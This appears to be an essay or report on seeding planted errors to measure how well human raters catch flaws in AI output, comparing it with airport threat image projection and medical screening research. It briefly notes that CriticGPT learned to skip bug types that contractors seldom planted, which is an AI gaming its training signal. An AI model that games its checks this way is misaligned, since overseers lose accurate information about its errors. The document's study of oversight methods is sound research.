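Raters no longer need other workers to help them find the tests, because pasting each item into a chatbot may be enough to pass them. It is hard to know how many raters do this, because those who break a rule against it have reason to hide it. But the temptation is strong, as the 2026 film experiments showed. People who lost money for wrong answers still asked a language model for help on most questions, although the model was almost always wrong.

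The questions that Liu and colleagues' method selects are especially vulnerable to raters who use a chatbot. A model answers these questions with the most confidence, so a chatbot will probably answer them correctly too. On the ordinary comparisons, the company would receive the chatbot's opinion and take it for a person's. Consistency checks would not expose the rater, since a chatbot usually gives the same answer each time, including to other raters who use it.

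A chatbot may find planted errors much more easily than natural ones, as the small model trained on sudoku did. A rater who relied on such a chatbot would have high recall in the employer's records but still miss most natural errors. Like a tell, the chatbot would let the rater earn the reward with little effort.

Employers could keep only planted errors that current chatbots miss, a stricter form of the rule that OpenAI gave its contractors. If a chatbot catches 90% of candidates, the inserter has to write ten errors for every one that survives, and the employer has to repeat the selection when better models appear. The surviving errors will also tend to be obscure, as with evasion payments.

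It may be simpler for the employer to run the chatbots on the output first and show raters a list of the errors the chatbots reported. Raters would then earn a catch payment only for errors not on the list, so pasting the output into the same chatbot would earn them nothing.

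## Airport screening: planted weapons in X-ray images

Airports planted targets for their staff to find long before AI companies did. In a practice called threat image projection, airport X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, and software records whether the security officer reports it.

The idea of planting artificial targets predates airport X-ray machines. In 1964, the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar operators and industrial inspectors more efficient.

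### What happens when an officer reports a weapon

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). The software adds an image of a weapon to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the weapon was planted. If it was, the officer checks the X-ray again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. A message also appears when an officer misses a planted weapon (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, 2005).

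When an officer reports a weapon that wasn't planted, airport staff can easily check by opening the bag. Employers of AI raters usually have to pay an expert to check a reported error that wasn't planted. However, an officer who learns that no weapon was planted may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A rater who learns that a reported error isn't on the employer's list of planted errors could make the same mistake and drop a valid objection.

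Many countries require threat image projection by law, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). At many airports under European Union rules, officers who detect less than a minimum share of the planted weapons must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again. In the United States, officers whose monthly score is too low must attend remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

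Some airports also reward or penalise officers according to their scores. Buser and colleagues mention this practice but did not compare officers with and without such rewards, so their results don't show whether the rewards help.

### People miss more of what they rarely see

Airports plant weapons partly because real ones are so rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People also decided much faster that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare.

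People could miss rare targets because they become worse at recognising them or less willing to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. When targets were rare, people's willingness to report one fell by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large change. Their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to find larger drops in willingness, so the true average drop may be smaller.

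The distinction comes from signal detection theory. Suppose every item a checker examines seems suspicious to some degree. Sound items score 0 on average and faulty ones score *a*, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The checker reports every item that scores above a threshold *t*. Then

recall = Φ(a − t)

false alarm rate = Φ(−t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The checker's ability is *a*, and a higher *t* means less willingness to report.

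The careful rater in the earlier payment example found 60% of the planted errors and raised a false alarm on 5% of the other items. This corresponds to an *a* of about 1.9 and a *t* of about 1.64. If the rater's ability stays the same and only the threshold moves, the results are as follows:

| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | 77% | 13% |
| 1.64 | 60% | 5% |
| 2.14 | 40% | 1.6% |

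Planting more errors can lower raters' threshold for flagging an error, so they catch more errors but raise more false alarms. If the employer stops planting errors, the threshold may rise again, which would push recall on natural errors below the recorded figure. Airports avoid this problem by planting weapons continuously. An AI company that plants errors only during an evaluation cannot assume that its raters will be as alert afterwards.

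False alarms increase when targets are very common. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier quotes the summary of a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target and people became too willing to report one. Targets are rare in airports and in most AI output, where the problem is that people are too reluctant to report them.

### Attempts to overcome the effect

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tested in 2007, including making people respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was interrupting the ordinary work with short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms.

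Rewards help too, but may not be enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when every target earned the same reward. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. This is one more reason to plant errors often instead of paying a large sum for each rare catch.

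Becker and colleagues describe another approach, in which people had to pick the item that looked most like the target instead of deciding whether a target was there. This eliminated the prevalence effect, but it also meant that people picked an item in every picture, even when there was no target. When people in another experiment had to pick an item and then decide whether it was a target, the effect returned at the second step. An employer could similarly ask raters to mark the most doubtful sentence in every output, but someone would then have to judge all of those sentences. Because most would be correct, that person might become just as reluctant to call one wrong.

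Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in willingness to report a target was larger in studies that told people after every picture whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback nearly always confirms that nothing was there, which probably strengthens the habit of saying so. Threat image projection avoids most of this feedback, because officers receive no message when they correctly pass an ordinary bag. Similarly, an employer who uses planted errors could report catches, misses and false alarms without confirming each correct report of "no errors".

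### Measuring recall without raising it

An employer can get a more realistic measurement by planting so few errors that checkers don't notice errors becoming more common. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, did this with mammograms. Over nine months, they inserted 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. Six radiologists later examined the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer.

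The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the special session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. With 50 cancers, chance could move the 30% figure up or down by about 13 percentage points. The radiologists may also have been more careful in the special session because they knew it was a study. Still, the difference is large and in the direction expected from the laboratory experiments.

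At 70% recall, a hospital's radiologists miss 30 cancers for every 70 they find. If the hospital used the special session's 88% recall in Mills's estimate, it would conclude that they had missed only about 10.

Measuring how many errors raters normally miss is slow, because a company has to plant few errors per item and therefore needs many items. Making raters more alert requires planting errors often, so one seeding rate can't fully serve both purposes.

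### Practice with one kind of target

Becker and colleagues examined whether planted targets also help people find targets of other kinds. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. One ordinary picture in ten contained a T. Adding 50 planted pictures to 250 ordinary ones increased the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary pictures. Each planted picture contained a T and was followed by feedback.

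In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and each letter appeared in a tenth of the ordinary pictures. When all the planted pictures contained the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. When the planted pictures contained both letters, recall improved for both.

A third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students. One letter appeared in 80% of the planted pictures and the other in 20%. Average recall on the ordinary pictures rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequently planted letter, so they were more likely to come across it. They did not examine more items before giving up.

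In these experiments, planting targets raised recall without a measurable increase in false alarms. This suggests that planting targets can do more than make people more willing to report one. However, students raised false alarms on only about 1% or 2% of the pictures, so a small increase would have been hard to detect.

Players of a baggage-screening game also missed rare targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to see, but Becker and colleagues ruled out that explanation by varying which letter they planted.

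Looking for letters is far simpler than checking code or a legal answer, but the result resembles what happened with CriticGPT, which learned not to report types of bug that contractors seldom planted. If an employer mostly plants wrong numbers, raters may get better at finding wrong numbers but no better at finding omissions.

### Weapons that don't fit the bag

The software chooses a weapon and a position at random, so the result can look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed nine officers. Five had seen weapons in impossible or unlikely positions, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. Four mentioned weapons placed where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. None had noticed a clue outside the image that a weapon was fake, such as a delay or a noise from the computer.

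The researchers then had 51 officers rate 600 planted images from one European airport, with at least 12 officers rating each image. They corrected the results for having deliberately included extra images that officers had missed. The table gives the share of images that the officers, on average, judged to have each fault:

| Fault | Share of planted images |
|---|---|
| Weapon in a physically unlikely position | 17% |
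| Weapon poorly aligned with the other items | 15% |
| Either of these | 24% |
| Unrealistic hiding place | 26% |
| Any of the above | 34% |

The officers rated only 14% of the images as artificial in general, perhaps because they did not notice some faults until the researchers asked about them. An earlier paper, *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2018), gives the same figures for unlikely positions and poor alignment, and reports that officers judged 80% of the images realistic. The two papers seem to use ratings from the same exercise, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one's findings.

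Most of the faults occurred when the software added weapons to loose items in a tray, such as shoes or keys. Officers found a fault in 65% of those images, compared with 8% of images with the weapon in a bag. A full bag has more places where a weapon could plausibly lie. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend planting more weapons in bags but continuing to plant some in trays, because officers might otherwise stop looking carefully at trays.

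Some airports can avoid the faults by using complete images of bags with weapons already inside, because someone can inspect these images in advance. This works only where officers can't see the actual luggage, because otherwise they would notice that the bag on the screen didn't match the one on the belt. Employers of AI raters don't have this constraint, so they can review every altered output before using it.

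### How much the tells helped

The ratings show that some planted weapons look artificial, but not whether officers use this to find them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 other officers from the same airport. In a simulated screening task, each officer examined 600 pictures, a quarter of which contained a planted weapon. Each weapon was shown to at least 20 officers, enough to calculate how often they missed it.

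They then used path analysis, a statistical method that estimates how several features affect one another and a final result. The effects below are standardised, so an effect of 0.50 means that the miss rate rises by half a standard deviation when the feature increases by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the image | Effect on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| Weapon hard to recognise from the angle shown | +0.50 |
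| Other items covering the weapon | +0.30 |
| Weapon poorly aligned with other items | −0.16 |
| Weapon in a physically unlikely position | −0.03, not statistically significant |

Officers were better at finding weapons that didn't line up with the items around them. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that an odd angle draws attention before a person recognises the object. An officer can't tell that a bomb passes through a shoe until they can tell the two apart, and by then they have probably found the bomb.

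Poor alignment had only a small overall effect. The researchers estimated that it lowered the miss rate on the affected images by 6.5 percentage points. About one image in six was poorly aligned, so correcting the alignment would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. The officers found 88% of the planted weapons, far more than they could have found by looking only for poor alignment.

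The researchers did not vary the alignment of the same weapon in the same bag, so the estimate depends on the assumptions behind the path analysis. Weapons were also much more common in the test than at the airport. The ratings could include only faults that officers consciously noticed, so other faults may help people without their knowing it.

Unrealistically easy images affected the detection rate more than poor alignment did. The rate fell by about 10 percentage points, roughly nine times the estimated effect of poor alignment, when Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded images of simple, uncluttered baggage. Such images are unrealistic because a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag. An employer who removes every sign that an error was planted can therefore still overestimate its raters' recall if the errors are in places where they are easy to spot.

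### Planted images and real objects

Airports also run covert tests, in which people they recruit try to carry real prohibited objects through security. Buser and colleagues compared the results of these tests with officers' scores on planted images. Their records covered four years at a European airport and included 1.2 million planted images, shown to 728 officers at a seeding rate of 2.9%. The comparison used nearly 1,200 covert tests of about 470 officers.

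Officers who found more planted weapons also found more real objects in covert tests. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. On average, officers found 79% of the real objects. On a test with that average success rate, officers who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images would succeed about 85% of the time, and those one standard deviation below average about 72%.

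This is good evidence that planted images can identify stronger and weaker officers, because a real object has none of the telltale signs that the software leaves in an image. But officers found a larger share of the planted weapons than of the real objects. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting an officer who finds 90% of planted weapons to find 90% of real ones.

The size of this gap depends partly on how the airport designs its covert tests. The odds of finding an object in the most complex tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest, after adjusting for other factors. Covert tests are staged, so they can't measure how often officers miss a weapon that a passenger is really trying to smuggle.

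An officer's willingness to report may also explain part of the relationship. Someone who flags bags at the slightest suspicion will do well on planted images and in covert tests, even without being better at recognising weapons. Buser and colleagues could not correct for this. The airport's software counted how often officers rejected ordinary bags, but many of those rejections were not false alarms, because the bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

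Earlier evidence was mixed. In 2017, Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between scores on planted images and covert tests in one dataset, but none in another. Miss rates also differ greatly between places. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, compared with 21% in the covert tests at the European airport.

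None of these comparisons shows whether planting images makes officers better at finding real weapons. All of the officers in Buser and colleagues' study saw planted images, so there was no comparison group.

### How many planted images a fair score requires

An airport that sends officers for retraining needs to know whether a low score reflects poor performance or bad luck. Suppose an officer finds 80% of planted weapons in the long run and the pass mark is 75%. This officer has about a 19% chance of falling below the pass mark after 50 planted images, but less than a 4% chance after 200.

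Buser and colleagues measured a related property, reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers. The rest is chance. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For example, if 100 planted images give a reliability of 0.7, 200 images give about 0.82. The formula closely matched the airport's records. Buser and colleagues used it to calculate how many images each officer would need to see within half a year:

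| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

They recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. In the last half-year, 82% of the officers had seen too few planted images for a reliability of 0.8, and none had seen enough for 0.9.

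The number of images needed rose because officers' average recall eventually passed 90%, leaving little difference between officers to measure. The officers may have become more skilled or learned to recognise images they had seen before, as crowd workers can with repeated gold questions. Buser and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when average recall approaches 90%.

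That would separate officers better, but it would also leave a harder set of images. An airport that did this repeatedly could no longer compare recall from one year to the next, since officers' scores might fall even if they screened just as well.

These sample sizes are a problem for employers of AI raters, whose work is much slower than screening bags. Over the four years, an officer's score needed an average of 214 planted images to reach a reliability of 0.8, or about 7,400 bags at a seeding rate of 2.9%. If raters differed from one another as little as these officers did, a rater would have to read 2,140 outputs at a seeding rate of 10%, which would take more than 700 hours at twenty minutes each. An employer could judge a whole team much sooner, or use individual scores only to decide whose work to examine more closely.

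### Clinicians who check AI advice

Hospitals could use the same method for doctors who supervise AI. The software would occasionally replace a correct suggestion with a wrong one, record whether the doctor objected, and reveal the change before anyone acted on it. Revealing the change matters more than at an airport, where officers simply examine the bag again. If the software failed to reveal it, a patient could receive the wrong treatment.

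Evans and colleagues showed with mammograms that known cases can feasibly be inserted into medical work. Becker and colleagues suggest that planted cases with feedback might help radiologists find rare cancers. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted cases in a breast screening task and found no improvement in sensitivity over double screening, in which a second person also checks the images. That comparison didn't involve AI, and it leaves open whether planted cases would help a doctor who works alone.

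A hospital would also have to consider how much correct advice its doctors might reject. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 suggestions and 100 of them are wrong. If planting errors lowered a doctor's threshold from 2.14 to 1.64, as in the earlier table, the doctor would catch 60 of the wrong suggestions instead of 40, but would also reject about 495 correct ones instead of 158. That is about 17 more correct suggestions rejected for each additional error caught. The hospital might accept this if a colleague could settle each objection in a minute, but not if each one led to another scan or a delay in treatment.
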